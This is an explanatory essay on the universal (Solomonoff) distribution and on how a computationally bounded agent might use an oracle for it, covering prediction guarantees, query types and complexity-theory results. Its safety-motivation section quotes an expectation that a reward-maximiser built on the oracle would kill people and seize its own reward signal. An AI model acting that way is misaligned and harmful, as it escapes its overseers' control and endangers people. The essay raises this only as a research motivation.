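# What a bounded agent could do with an oracle for the universal distribution

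## What is the universal distribution, and what would an oracle for it answer?

The universal distribution is a probability distribution over sequences of data. It gives high probability to sequences that a short computer program can produce and low probability to those that only long programs can. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a general method of induction, a way to use any record of the past to assign probabilities to what comes next. It has guarantees as a predictor that no practical method can match, but no computer can calculate it. A program can keep getting closer to the right values, but there is no way to tell how far off it still is.

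In *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations*, Cole Wyeth asks how an agent with little computing power, such as a human, should pursue its goals if it can put a few questions to an oracle for the universal distribution. The oracle is an imaginary device that reports the distribution correctly. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which plans with a relative of the universal distribution.

The questions such an oracle could answer are all questions of sequence prediction. Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, gives everyday cases: the chance of rain tomorrow given the weather so far, or the next number after 1, 4, 9, 16. Each case supplies a string of symbols and asks for odds on the next one. Since bits can encode any finite alphabet, strings of 0s and 1s are enough for the theory. A predictor is then a function ρ that assigns to each finite string x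 the probability ρ(x) that the data begin with x. Forecasts follow by division: the probability that the symbol a comes next, given x, is

ρ(a | x) = ρ(xa) / ρ(x)

The result depends on the choice of ρ, which a statistician normally picks to suit the problem. Solomonoff wanted one choice that would work for every problem.

### Two definitions of the same thing

Hay (2007), in *Universal Semimeasures*, explains the idea with a computer that runs a program about which nobody knows anything. Each bit of the program is as likely to be 0 as 1, so any particular program of n bits has probability 2^(−n). The probability that the output begins with x is the sum over all the programs that make it do so:

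ξ_U(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over programs p whose output on U begins with x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits, and U is a universal machine, a fixed computer that can run any program. The sum includes only minimal programs. A program is minimal if U has read all of it, and nothing after it, when U prints the last symbol of x. No minimal program is the beginning of another, so the sum counts each sequence of coin flips at most once and never exceeds one.

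Consider two strings of 1,000 bits, one that alternates (010101…) and one that records 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. Suppose the program "print 01 for ever" takes 20 bits on U (a made-up figure, since the real one depends on U). That program alone gives the alternating string a probability of at least 2^(−20), about one in a million. The coin-toss string almost certainly has no program much shorter than "print the following" followed by the 1,000 bits, so its probability is about 2^(−1000), up to a constant factor. A model that assumes fair coin tosses would give both strings a probability of exactly 2^(−1000).

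The standard measure of this difference is Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. K(x) is perhaps a few dozen bits for the alternating string, whose program must also specify where to stop, and about 1,000 bits for the coin tosses. The comparison would be useless for four-bit strings, because the overhead of writing any program would far exceed the bits saved by using the pattern.

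After a thousand alternating bits, ξ_U predicts that the pattern will most likely continue. A program that breaks the pattern has to contain the position of the break, which makes the program longer. For a run of zeros, Hutter and Muchnik, in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, put the probability of a break at position n at about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, and the same reasoning applies to 0101…. For n near 1,000, K(n) is at most about 17 bits plus a constant, which suggests a chance of very roughly one in 100,000. Breaks are more likely at round numbers such as 1,048,576, which is 2^20 and so has a much shorter description than most of its neighbours.

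The second definition starts from hypotheses. A hypothesis ν is itself an assignment of probabilities to strings: a fair coin, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a model of the weather. The universal distribution averages all of them, with more weight on the simple ones:

ξ_U(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν

K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. The two technical words in that line need explaining, and Hutter (2011), in *Universal Learning Theory*, tells how they got there. Solomonoff first averaged over all computable probability distributions. No program can list that class, because no program can decide in general whether another program will ever finish its answer (the halting problem). Leonid Levin got round this by making the class slightly larger. A function is lower semicomputable if a program can approximate it from below, producing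 better and better lower bounds with no known limit on the remaining error. A semimeasure is a probability assignment that may leak:

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1)

An ordinary probability measure has equality there and gives the empty string probability one. A program can list Levin's wider class, which includes ξ_U.

The leak occurs because a machine that has printed x may halt, or may loop for ever without printing again. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, interpret the missing amount, ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1), as the probability that the data end at x, and assign it to an extra "no more output" symbol. Someone forecasting the weather can ignore this possibility, but it matters more to an agent whose own future is the data. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that some people interpret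 such hypotheses as implying a chance of death.

The two formulas agree to within a constant factor. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) shows that the two definitions generate exactly the same set of priors if one varies the universal machine in the first and the weights in the second, ignoring the value at the empty string. Half of the proof consists of regrouping the programs for U. Every working program for U is a code naming some machine T, followed by a program for T. Grouping the programs by code turns the sum over programs into a weighted sum over machines, where each machine contributes the probability that it prints x when fed random bits. Every lower semicomputable semimeasure arises from some such machine, so a sum over deterministic programs already includes biased coins and noisy weather models.

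### What the predictor guarantees

Suppose a computable process μ generates the data. It might be a loaded die, or the laws of physics plus some noise. Since μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, dropping every other term can only make the sum smaller:

ξ_U(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x), for every string x

The universal distribution dominates every other distribution in its class, meaning that it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other distribution gives it.

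The main guarantee takes two more steps. Score a forecaster by log loss: after each symbol, charge it minus the natural logarithm of the probability it had given to that symbol. Conditional probabilities multiply, so the charges add up to minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole string. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives

−ln ξ_U(x) ≤ −ln μ(x) + K(μ) ln 2

When the data are drawn from μ, the expected loss of ξ_U exceeds that of a forecaster who knew μ from the start by at most K(μ) ln 2. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the string, so it limits the total extra loss over all time. It also doesn't require the symbols to be independent or the process to stay the same over time.

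If the true process takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total extra loss is at most 693 units, however long the forecasting continues. Because this total is finite, the gap between forecast and truth must shrink towards zero. Hutter and Muchnik use this to bound the number of bad forecasts, meaning steps at which the gap is at least ε. They measure the gap by the Hellinger distance, the sum of squared differences between the square roots of the two sets of probabilities. The expected number of bad forecasts is at most K(μ) ln 2 / ε, which is about 69,000 for 1,000 bits and ε = 0.01. The probability of greatly exceeding that number falls exponentially.

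Choosing different weights would hardly improve the bound. Hutter shows that any other prior that a short program can compute gives a bound that is weaker, or better by at most a constant, and by a counting argument, errors on the order of K(μ) are unavoidable for most μ. People worry more about the constants than about the theory, because the proofs leave the constants unspecified. Hay guesses that "sufficiently long" data means something like 2^20 (about a million) bits. On that guess, a description of next week's weather in words is too short, but temperature and pressure readings from a whole country are probably long enough.

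The theorem limits how many bad forecasts there are but not when they come, and Hutter says explicitly that in general nobody can determine when. This is a weakness for an agent that can ask only a few questions. An agent that consults the oracle once, for its most important decision, knows that the total number of bad forecasts is finite, and small if the world is simple, but it can't conclude from the bound that this forecast is a good one.

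### Approximation without a known error

A simple program can approximate ξ_U(x) by running all programs side by side, giving each a little more time in every round, and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total never falls, and it converges to ξ_U(x). But a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may still print x at step two billion, so we can never tell how close the total is to ξ_U(x).

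*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a short proof that no program can compute ξ_U to any desired precision with a known error. If one could, another program could use it to generate a sequence bit by bit, writing 0 when ξ_U gives 1 a probability above one half and writing 1 otherwise. Each bit would then have probability at most one half, so ξ_U would give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^(−t). But because a program generates the sequence, dominance requires ξ_U to give all of its beginnings at least some fixed positive probability. These two bounds contradict each other when t is large.

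Forecasts consist of conditional probabilities, which are harder to compute. ξ_U(a | x) is a ratio of two quantities whose estimates only increase, but the estimate of the ratio can rise, fall and rise again as slow programs produce their output. Leike and Hutter prove that these conditionals are not lower semicomputable, only limit-computable. This means that some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the right value, but doesn't indicate when the guesses are close. Such values are also called anytime computable, because one can stop the program at any time and take the current guess. An ordinary computer can't approximate anything harder than limit-computable values.

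In the thought experiment, the oracle fixes this one defect. The agent names a tolerance, such as one part in a million or one in 2^2000, and the oracle returns a number that is certain to be within that tolerance of ξ_U's value. "Perfectly accurate" therefore means that the answer matches ξ_U. Only the guarantee above bears on how well ξ_U matches the world. For example, the oracle could correctly report that ξ_U gives rain an 80% chance on a day when the true chance is 30%.

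### Another distribution with nearly the same credentials

The oracle could report a different distribution. The choice of U already leaves some freedom, and a mixture of only the computable measures, which has no leaks, looks like a more natural candidate. For a long time this mixture seemed out of reach. Hutter and Muchnik conjectured in 2004 that their version of it was not limit-computable. Leike and Hutter later proved a similar result about what remains of ξ_U after removing every program whose output eventually stops. For some universal machines, no anytime algorithm exists for it.

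In August 2026 Wyeth, who had worked out the algorithm with Aram Ebtekar and Hutter, proved that a limit-computable mixture of all computable measures exists. The trick is to repair faulty programs instead of striking them out:

- Take any program that purports to compute a measure by supplying narrower and narrower intervals for the probability of each string. Run it for longer and longer, and collect the intervals as constraints.
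- Check at each stage that the intervals nest, that the probabilities add up and that the empty string gets probability one. Then pick, by a fixed rule, a measure that fits the constraints collected so far.
- If the program is sound, the constraints pile up and squeeze the choice down to the very measure it computes.
- If it breaks a rule or gets stuck, no more constraints arrive and the last choice stands. Finitely many constraints fit into a finite program, so this measure is computable too.

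Every program is therefore assigned a computable measure, and every computable measure is assigned to at least one program. A weighted sum of these measures, with weights that add up to one, is a proper probability measure. The procedure converges, but nobody can tell when it has, because nobody can tell which programs are stuck for good.

The new mixture dominates every computable measure, so the guarantee can be derived as before, with the logarithm of one over the weight of μ in place of K(μ) ln 2. Its conditionals are limit-computable, like those of ξ_U. Only ξ_U has lower semicomputable unconditional values, but this may not matter much because forecasting needs the conditionals. ξ_U also has a real advantage in prediction, because its log loss is lower on some infinite sequences. The new mixture, however, has no missing probability, so the theory doesn't have to handle awkward finite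 sequences. On balance, the case for ξ_U as the one canonical prior is weaker than it was. The thought experiment works with either mixture, because an oracle for the new one would come with the same kind of guarantee.

### Three things to ask

"Access to the universal distribution" could mean any of several services, and they differ in what they are worth to someone with few questions.

- A string query supplies a string x and a tolerance, and returns ξ_U(x).
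- A next-symbol query supplies a history h, the record of everything the agent has done and received so far, and returns the probability of each possible next symbol.
- A rollout query supplies a history and a number of steps m, and returns one possible future, drawn at random with the probabilities that ξ_U gives to continuations of h. It contains no numbers, only a sample of what might happen. Because of the leak, it can stop short of m steps.

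An agent can convert some of these kinds of query into others. It can compute a forecast from two string queries by dividing ξ_U(ha) by ξ_U(h), if the tolerance is fine enough. For a history as irregular as the 1,000 coin tosses, both numbers are around 2^(−1000), so answers correct to six decimal places would both be zero and the ratio would be undefined. The agent can also produce an m-step rollout from m next-symbol queries by drawing each symbol itself before asking for the next. Estimating probabilities from rollouts takes many more queries, because the agent can only count how often something happens. It needs on the order of 10,000 rollouts to estimate a middling probability to within a percentage point, and a one-in-a-million disaster would appear about once in a million rollouts.

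Rollouts from an empty history need no oracle. Hutter points out that feeding coin flips to a universal machine as its program produces an exact sample from ξ_U in its first form, though the machine may stop producing output without any sign that it has, so the wait for the next symbol can be endless. These are samples of computable sequences in general, but the agent wants ones that begin with its own history h, and the oracle adds the ability to condition on that history. Without it, the agent could discard every run that doesn't match h, but this would take 1/ξ_U(h) runs on average: about a million for the alternating string, if its 20-bit program carries most of the weight, and about 2^1000 for the string of coin tosses. A real history, which includes weather and other people, is far closer to the second case.

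### The problem as Wyeth states it

The agent also has a utility function u, which scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Hay gives the example of a racing driver who values first place at 1, second at 0.5 and third at 0. A safe strategy gives him probabilities of 5%, 80% and 15% for the three places, so its expected utility is 0.45. A risky strategy has an expected utility of 0.22, so he drives safely. This calculation is easy because the driver is given the probabilities. Wyeth's agent has to get them from the oracle, and there are far more possible futures than questions it may ask.

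The problem is how the agent should optimise u with a "small" number of queries, though *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* does not specify how many that is. Wyeth lets the strength of the queries vary, down to an oracle that offers only rollouts. He recommends starting with a finite horizon, a fixed number of future steps that the agent takes into account. For an unlimited future he requires u to be continuous, so that events far enough ahead can change the score only slightly. Otherwise no human could evaluate an infinite history. ξ_U treats the agent's own actions as more data to predict, whereas the variant behind AIXI takes the actions as given and predicts only what the environment returns. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine this mismatch in detail in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

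Wyeth asks for safety reasons. Since at least Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, researchers have discussed question-answering systems that would have no goals of their own. Wyeth sets aside whether such a system could be built and asks whether people could use a correct one to pursue their goals more effectively. He rejects the obvious plan of approximating AIXI by attaching a reward-maximiser to the oracle, because he expects that the result "would probably kill us and then wirehead" (seize control of its own reward signal). He wonders whether "some form of cyborgism", in which a human and the oracle work together, would do better. The list leaves all of this open, including how much worse off an agent would be with rollouts alone than with an oracle that also reports probabilities.

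## What could the agent compute with the oracle that it could not compute alone?

The oracle only predicts how strings continue, but an agent can put many computing problems in that form. Suppose the agent wants to know which Go positions are ones where the player to move can force a win. It fixes a list of positions on larger and larger boards, writes down the answers in order as 0s and 1s, and asks for the next bit. A short program can produce the whole string by searching every line of play from each position in turn. This would take impractically long on all but the smallest boards, but the universal distribution weights programs by length alone, so the program gets the same weight as a fast one of the same length.

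### Answering by example

The bound on log loss that follows from dominance also limits the number of mistakes. If the program that produces the answers is k bits long, the oracle's total loss on the list is at most k ln 2, plus a constant. Whenever the oracle gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, the right one has a probability of at most one half, which adds at least ln 2 to the loss. So the oracle favours the wrong answer at most about k times, however long the list. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state that the error probabilities also add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. If the Go program takes 5,000 bits (a made-up figure), the oracle favours the wrong answer for at most about 5,000 of infinitely many positions. Neither bound depends on how long the program takes to run.

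The agent needs correctly answered examples for this, because each forecast assumes that the history contains the true answers to all earlier questions. It can solve the small boards itself and then ask about a large one, so it helps to put the easy cases first. The first hard case still carries some risk, because the program "search for T steps, then give up and answer 0" agrees with the true program on every easy position and fails on some hard ones. This program is about K(T) bits longer than the true one, so it gets roughly 2^(−K(T)) as much weight. A round number such as T = 2^100 might take 10 to 15 bits to describe, which would leave a chance of roughly one in 1,000 to one in 30,000 that the oracle's answers go wrong once the positions are too hard for the agent to check.

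### The halting problem

Some questions can't be answered by any program, however long it runs. If we number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, no program can compute the list that has a 1 for each program that halts and a 0 for each that runs for ever. This list would be valuable. For example, a program that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture about whole numbers halts exactly if the conjecture is false, so its entry in the list would settle the conjecture.

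The bound above doesn't apply to the whole list, since no value of k works for it. But a short program can produce the first n answers if it contains n and the number of the first n programs that halt. It runs all n programs side by side, waits until that many have halted, and writes 0 for the rest, which will never halt. Each number takes about log n bits (base 2), so the complexity of the first n answers is at most about 2 log n, plus lower-order terms for marking where each number ends and a constant for the counting program. For a million programs, 2 log n is about 40. The oracle loses at least one bit each time it favours a wrong answer, so it does this at most about 40 times in the first million, plus the lower-order terms and the constant.

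Rounding n up to a power of two halves this figure. A handful of bits can describe 2^20, which is slightly more than a million, and the count of halting programs up to that point takes about 20 more. The program prints more answers than the agent needs, but it still counts, because ξ_U(x) includes every program whose output begins with x. The limit is then about 20 mistakes, plus a few and the constant. This doesn't contradict a theorem by Martin Kummer, cited by Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008) in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, that for some lists of this kind the first n answers have a complexity of at least 2 log n, minus a constant, for infinitely many n. Kummer's figure is for printing exactly n answers and stopping, and a forecaster doesn't have to know where the string stops.

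About 20 bits are therefore enough to recover a million answers, but recovering them takes as long as the slowest of the programs that halt. In 1968 Janis Barzdins proved a lemma, which Daylight and colleagues restate, on how much a time limit can lengthen such descriptions. It applies to lists of yes-or-no answers where a program can confirm every yes, as it can with halting. Given n, the first n answers on any such list can be described in at most log n bits plus a constant if there is no time limit. But for some such list, the description needs at least a fixed fraction of n bits under any computable time limit, where the fraction depends on the limit.

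Therefore, no program that always finishes can predict that list as well as the oracle does. If one could predict it with few mistakes, the program and a record of its mistakes would together be a short and reasonably fast description of the list, which the lemma rules out. Every such program gets at least some fixed fraction of the answers wrong, while the oracle's mistakes grow only like log n.

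To ask about program 1,000,000, the agent must again supply a true history, which here means the correct answers for the 999,999 programs before it. If it fills gaps with the oracle's own forecasts, then after the first uncorrected mistake the history no longer matches the true sequence, and the bound doesn't cover later forecasts. The agent can discover that a forecast of "never" was wrong if the program halts, but running a program can't show that a forecast of "halts" was wrong, because the program might still halt later.

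With string queries and unlimited time, the agent would not need examples. To find out whether a program p halts, it writes a second program q, ℓ bits long, that runs p and then prints a 1.

- The agent asks for ξ_U(1), the probability that the output begins with 1, with a tolerance of a quarter of 2^(−ℓ).
- It then approximates ξ_U(1) from below, by running all programs side by side, until the total is within half of 2^(−ℓ) of the oracle's figure.
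- The weight still missing is now less than 2^(−ℓ). If q hasn't printed by then, it never will, because its weight alone would push the total too high.

This method takes one query and is certain to be right. But the agent has to wait until almost every program of that size that will ever print a 1 has done so, and no computable function bounds how long that takes. The method is therefore useless to an agent with little computing power. Whether a faster method exists depends on U.

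### Questions that arrive in any order

So far the agent has drawn up the list of questions itself, but in ordinary life the questions come from outside. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) uses the example of reading handwriting, where the history is a series of images, each followed by the letter it shows. A fairly simple rule leads from image to letter, but the images may not follow any simple program, or even any computable distribution. The argument from dominance then gives a poor bound or none, because k has to cover the images as well as the rule.

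Lattimore and colleagues prove that the forecasts of the letters still converge to the truth, whatever the images are, if the agent divides the probabilities of 0 and 1 by their sum. This removes the probability that the data end there. Without this correction, the forecasts of ξ_U may never converge, even on the rule "every second bit repeats the bit before it", for some choices of the free bits. A next-symbol query returns both probabilities, so the correction needs no extra query. The theorem also covers inputs that are themselves programs, as long as each one prints at least one bit and the answer is the first bit it prints, so the oracle's forecasts converge to these answers from examples alone.

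The 2011 proof gives no rate of convergence. Bauwens and Kuznetsov supplied one in October 2026 for classifiers (rules that answer yes or no) that run within some fixed computable time limit. If the classifier's program is k bits long, the squares of the error probabilities add up to at most a constant times k³ (log k)⁴, whatever the inputs. Their example is a classifier that tells black-and-white films from colour films, which is simple even though any realistic distribution over films is extremely complex. Each time the oracle gives the wrong answer a probability of at least one half, the sum grows by at least a quarter, so the number of such mistakes is finite. The bound is weak in practice. For a classifier of 1,000 bits, the formula gives about 10^13 before multiplying by the unknown constant, which depends on the time limit. Raising the error probabilities to a power closer to 1, instead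 of squaring them, brings the bound's growth down towards k² but increases the constant. The time limit also excludes the example of running arbitrary programs.

The proof borrows from the halving algorithm. There are about 2^k candidate classifiers of up to k bits. A learner that always predicts what the majority of the remaining candidates predict eliminates at least half of them with every mistake, so it makes at most about k mistakes. An agent with enough computing power could do this without an oracle and would have a better guarantee, but it would have to run 2^k programs, which the oracle makes unnecessary.

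However, Bauwens and Kuznetsov also show that the plain sum of the error probabilities can grow without limit, though very slowly, even if the correct answer is always 0. This can't happen with a variant that, like the mixture behind AIXI, takes the inputs as given and predicts only the answers. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* left open whether the forecasts converge when the answers are partly random, with computable odds. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves that they do for a predictor built on reflective oracles, which can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. The question is still open for ξ_U.

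An agent that can choose its examples might draw them from the universal distribution. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi studied this in 1991 for learners that see random labelled examples and must find, in reasonable time, a rule that is probably almost right. They used the discrete form of the distribution, m(x), the probability that a machine fed random bits prints x and halts. If a learner can learn a class of rules from examples drawn from m, the rules it finds also work on inputs from any computable distribution P. This again follows from dominance, because no set of inputs is more than 2^(K(P)) times as likely under P as under m, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, a rule that fails on one input in a million under m fails on at most about one in a thousand under a distribution with a 10-bit description.

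Simple inputs also appear early in samples from m. An input with a 10-bit description turns up about once in a thousand draws, so a sample of moderate size includes nearly all the simplest cases. *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* mentions Li and Vitányi's related result that, under m, an algorithm's average running time is of the same order as its worst-case running time. This is because the worst input of each length has a short description, "the input of length n on which this algorithm is slowest", so m gives it a substantial share of the probability for that length. An agent that draws practice problems from m will therefore get hard ones as well as simple ones, but it still needs someone to label them.

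### Telling random strings from structured ones

Theorists have gone further with a different kind of question, which requires no solved examples. Call a string random if no program shorter than it prints it, and let R be the set of all random strings. Suppose the agent can compute only in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length, but can ask whether any given string is in R. P^R is the class of problems such an agent can solve.

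The coding theorem connects these questions to ξ_U. It states that m(x) equals 2^(−K(x)) up to a constant factor, so all the programs for x together contribute at most a constant multiple of what the shortest one contributes. ξ_U(x) can be far larger than m(x) for a string such as a long run of zeros, because K(x) includes the bits needed to specify where the string ends. The agent can avoid this problem by marking the end of the string, for instance by writing every bit twice and adding 01. No marked string is the beginning of another, so their probabilities under ξ_U add up to at most one, and the coding theorem applies to them too. One string query on the marked string, with a fine enough tolerance, then gives K(x) to within a constant number of bits.

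The agent could use the oracle to distinguish the output of a pseudorandom generator from coin tosses. Such a generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string, which is supposed to look like coin tosses to anyone without unlimited computing power. Suppose a generator has 400 bits of code and turns 1,000 random bits into 2,000. Every string it produces has a description of about 1,400 bits, the code followed by the seed, so ξ_U gives it a probability of at least about 2^(−1400). The probabilities of all 2,000-bit strings add up to at most one, so at most about 2^1400 of them, or one in 2^600, can be that likely. The agent therefore asks for ξ_U of the string, with a tolerance somewhat below 2^(−1400), and knows almost for certain whether it came from the generator or from a coin.

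This works against every computable generator whose output is sufficiently longer than its seed, but the agent needs the oracle to give it probabilities. An agent that can only draw rollouts can still predict the next bit, since the next bit of a rollout will usually be correct. However, it will never estimate a probability as small as 2^(−1400) by counting rollouts.

### From breaking generators to solving problems

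A generator can be built from a hard problem so that anyone who can recognise its output can solve the problem. Eric Allender, Harry Buhrman and others used this in 2006 to prove that P^R contains PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Hirahara (2020), in *Unexpected Hardness Results for Kolmogorov Complexity Under Uniform Reductions*, extended the result to EXP^NP. These are the problems a computer can solve in exponential time if it gets instant answers to questions of the form "is there a solution that passes this quick check?", where the questions may be exponentially long. Allender had conjectured that results of this kind could not go this far.

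Sheffield and Wang (2024), in *What Can You Do with an Oracle for the Random Strings?*, give a readable version of the proof. It takes one of the hardest problems in EXP^NP and proceeds roughly as follows:

- Write the answers for all inputs of a given length in one enormous table, and add redundancy with an error-correcting code, so that even a copy with nearly half its entries wrong determines a short list of candidates for the original. Nobody has to write this table out, since the proof only needs it to be computable.
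- The generator picks k random positions in the table and outputs them, followed by the k entries found there. Its output is only k bits longer than its seed, where k is about 100 times the logarithm of the length of a position. Even so, the output is never in R.
- Now replace the entries by coin tosses, one after another. With tosses alone, the string is in R at least half the time, and with true entries alone it never is. Somewhere along the way, then, replacing a single entry must change the odds noticeably. At that point the oracle's reply lets the agent guess an unknown entry slightly better than chance.
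- To do this the agent needs the true entries that come before, which it can't compute. It guesses them. All the guesses are right with a probability of at least 2^(−k), and because k is only logarithmic, a polynomial number of attempts is enough.
- The error-correcting code turns guesses slightly better than chance into a list of small circuits, one of which solves the problem for every input of that length. A procedure called a selector then finds the right answer, provided at least one circuit on the list is always correct.

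The guessing is feasible because the stretch in the second step is short, but only a very good test of randomness can detect such a short stretch. A threshold on ξ_U(x) would work as well as R, since the proof works with any test that rejects all of the generator's output and accepts at least half of all strings. So an agent with string queries and a coin can solve every problem in EXP^NP in polynomial time. This is a proven gain for some of these problems, because it has been known since the 1960s that some problems solvable in exponential time have no polynomial-time solution. Hirahara (2020), in *Unexpected Power of Random Strings*, proves that an agent with exponential time of its own could solve the whole exponential-time hierarchy, a series of classes built on top of EXP^NP, with a list of questions fixed in advance.

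### How much depends on the universal machine

There is also an upper limit on what an agent can compute regardless of the choice of U. It applies to prefix-free machines, on which no valid program is the beginning of another, as in the definition of K(x). The problems in P^R for every such machine include all of EXP^NP and lie within EXPSPACE, the problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. Sheffield and Wang explain that the proof of the upper limit takes a problem outside EXPSPACE and builds a universal machine for which every polynomial-time method of solving it fails. Giving a chosen string a shorter program removes that string from R, which can make a method fail on some input. Such changes are limited because the weights 2^(−K(x)) may not add up to more than one.

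Allender, Friedman and Gasarch originally proved the theorem only for computable problems. Cai, Downey and colleagues (2014) showed in *Random Strings and Truth-Table Degrees of Turing Complete C.E. Sets* that no uncomputable problem meets its other conditions. The limit holds for questions about complexity, but a string query returns many digits of ξ_U(x), and the proof doesn't cover what an agent might learn from the later digits.

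The halting problem is therefore out of reach for a polynomial-time agent on at least some prefix-free machines. For plain complexity, where programs need not mark their own end, the matter stayed open for longer, and Allender offered $1,000 for an answer. Milovanov (2025), in *On the computational power of C-random strings*, first built a universal machine on which the agent can solve the halting problem. A simpler version of the trick uses exact complexity values:

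- Start with a universal machine on which the shortest program for every string has an even length.
- On the new machine, 00 followed by an old program does what the old program did.
- A 1 followed by an old program also does what the old program did, but prints the result x only if x, read as a program, halts.

If x halts, its shortest description begins with 1 and has an odd length. If it doesn't, the length is even. The parity of the complexity of x therefore reveals whether x halts, even though the new machine is still universal and its shortest descriptions are at most two bits longer than the old one's. To get the same effect from R alone, Milovanov replaces x with a random fingerprint, which is almost always close to random.

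Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, built a machine of the opposite kind, on which no polynomial-time agent can solve the halting problem, even if it can ask for exact complexity values. The proof uses the fact that an agent that could solve the halting problem could also count the strings of complexity at most m by binary search, asking "are there at least j such strings?" about m times. Milovanov goes through all polynomial-time methods and adds short programs to the machine so that each method gets this count wrong for some m.

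Kummer showed in the 1990s that on every universal machine for plain complexity, a computable procedure turns any halting question into a list of strings, and knowing which of them are random settles the question. The procedure needs more than polynomial time, and Milovanov's result shows that on some machines no polynomial-time method can replace it. But Andrei Muchnik found a prefix-free machine on which no method with a computable time limit extracts the halting problem from R. On that machine, the only methods left are those with no such limit, like the one that waits for ξ_U(1).

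The choice of universal machine U usually adds at most a constant to a forecaster's loss, but here it determines whether the agent can answer a whole class of questions. With any U, the oracle lets the agent solve every problem in EXP^NP, plus whatever else it can solve by supplying true examples.

### How exact the oracle has to be

These results fail if the oracle becomes a little less exact. *On Randomized Reductions to the Random Strings* (Saks and Santhanam, 2022) considers an agent that fixes its questions in advance, asks only about reasonably long strings, and learns their complexity with an error that grows faster than log n. Every computable problem this agent can solve lies in AM ∩ coAM, the class of problems for which an untrusted expert can convince a fast checker of the correct answer, whether yes or no, in a brief exchange. With an error of order log n, the same kind of agent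 can solve every problem in NEXP, where solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A string query is accurate to within a constant, which is within the error that the NEXP result allows.

Even an enormous time limit does similar damage. *Reductions to the Set of Random Strings* (Allender, Buhrman and colleagues, 2014) replaces R with the set of strings that have no shorter program finishing within t steps, where t may be any sufficiently fast-growing computable function. A polynomial-time agent with the true R can construct long random strings by extending a short one step by step, and the proof that P^R contains PSPACE relies on this. The agent can't construct any long string in the time-limited set, because a program with time t could work out all the oracle's replies about shorter strings by brute force and retrace the agent's steps, so any long string the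 agent produces has a short and sufficiently fast description. With this set as its oracle, the agent can't solve every problem in PSPACE unless small circuits can too, which few theorists believe.

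## How close could a fast program come to the oracle?

An agent without an oracle has to rely on a program that finishes in reasonable time, and no such program can predict every computable sequence well. The proof that no program computes ξ_U also applies to any forecaster. It uses a program that runs the forecaster to defeat it, and this program is about as fast as the forecaster. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Tom Sterkenburg's 2018 finding that no computable approximation of Solomonoff's method can have any of the method's optimality properties.

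Outside such proofs, few data sources are designed to run the agent's own forecaster and defeat it. The agent might settle for good forecasts of samplable data, meaning data that some program generates from coin flips in polynomial time. If a computer could simulate physics efficiently, samplable data would include everything the agent will ever observe.

### A universal distribution with a time limit

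Feed the universal machine U a string of t random bits and stop it after t steps. The time-bounded universal distribution, Q^t, gives the probability of each possible output:

Q^t(x) = the probability that U, run for t steps on t random bits, outputs x

Unlike ξ_U, this is computable by trying all 2^t inputs, though that becomes infeasible once t reaches about a hundred. Forecasts use the probability that the output begins with x.

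Hirahara and Nanashima (2023) show in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* that Q^t dominates every samplable distribution if t is large enough. Suppose a d-bit program generates the data quickly. The random input to U begins with that program with probability at least 2^(−O(d)), so Q^t gives every string at least that fraction of its true probability. By the same log loss argument as before, Q^t predicts such data almost as well as ξ_U does.

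The difference between the two distributions on a particular string is its computational depth:

cd^t(x) = −log Q^t(x) − K(x)

The probability that U prints x within t steps, given that it prints x at all, is roughly 2^(−cd^t(x)). A record of coin tosses is shallow because the fast program "print the following", with the record included, is about as short as any program that prints it. The lists in Barzdins's lemma are deep because every short program that prints them is extremely slow.

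Fast processes almost never produce deep strings. For samplable data and a large enough t, the probability that the depth exceeds k is at most t·2^(−k), up to a constant factor. With t at a billion steps, a depth above 70 has probability about one in a trillion. So on the data the agent can expect to see, the time limit makes forecasts only slightly worse, and the remaining difficulty is the computation that Q^t's forecasts require.

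### Fast prediction or cryptography, but not both

Sampling from Q^t takes only coin flips and t steps of computing. The difficulty, as with ξ_U, is conditioning on a history. *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) linked this difficulty to one-way functions. A function f is one-way if a computer can evaluate it in polynomial time but no polynomial-time algorithm, given f(x) for a random x, can find an input with that output, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist.

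Suppose that no one-way function exists. Consider the function that runs t random bits on U for t steps and returns the first n bits of the output. This function is fast to compute, so some fast algorithm inverts it. Given a history h of n bits, the algorithm finds a program that prints h, and the rest of that program's output is a possible continuation of h. If the algorithm picks at random among all the programs that print h, the continuation is a rollout from Q^t. Impagliazzo and Michael Luby had already shown that, without one-way functions, a fast algorithm can make this random choice almost perfectly.

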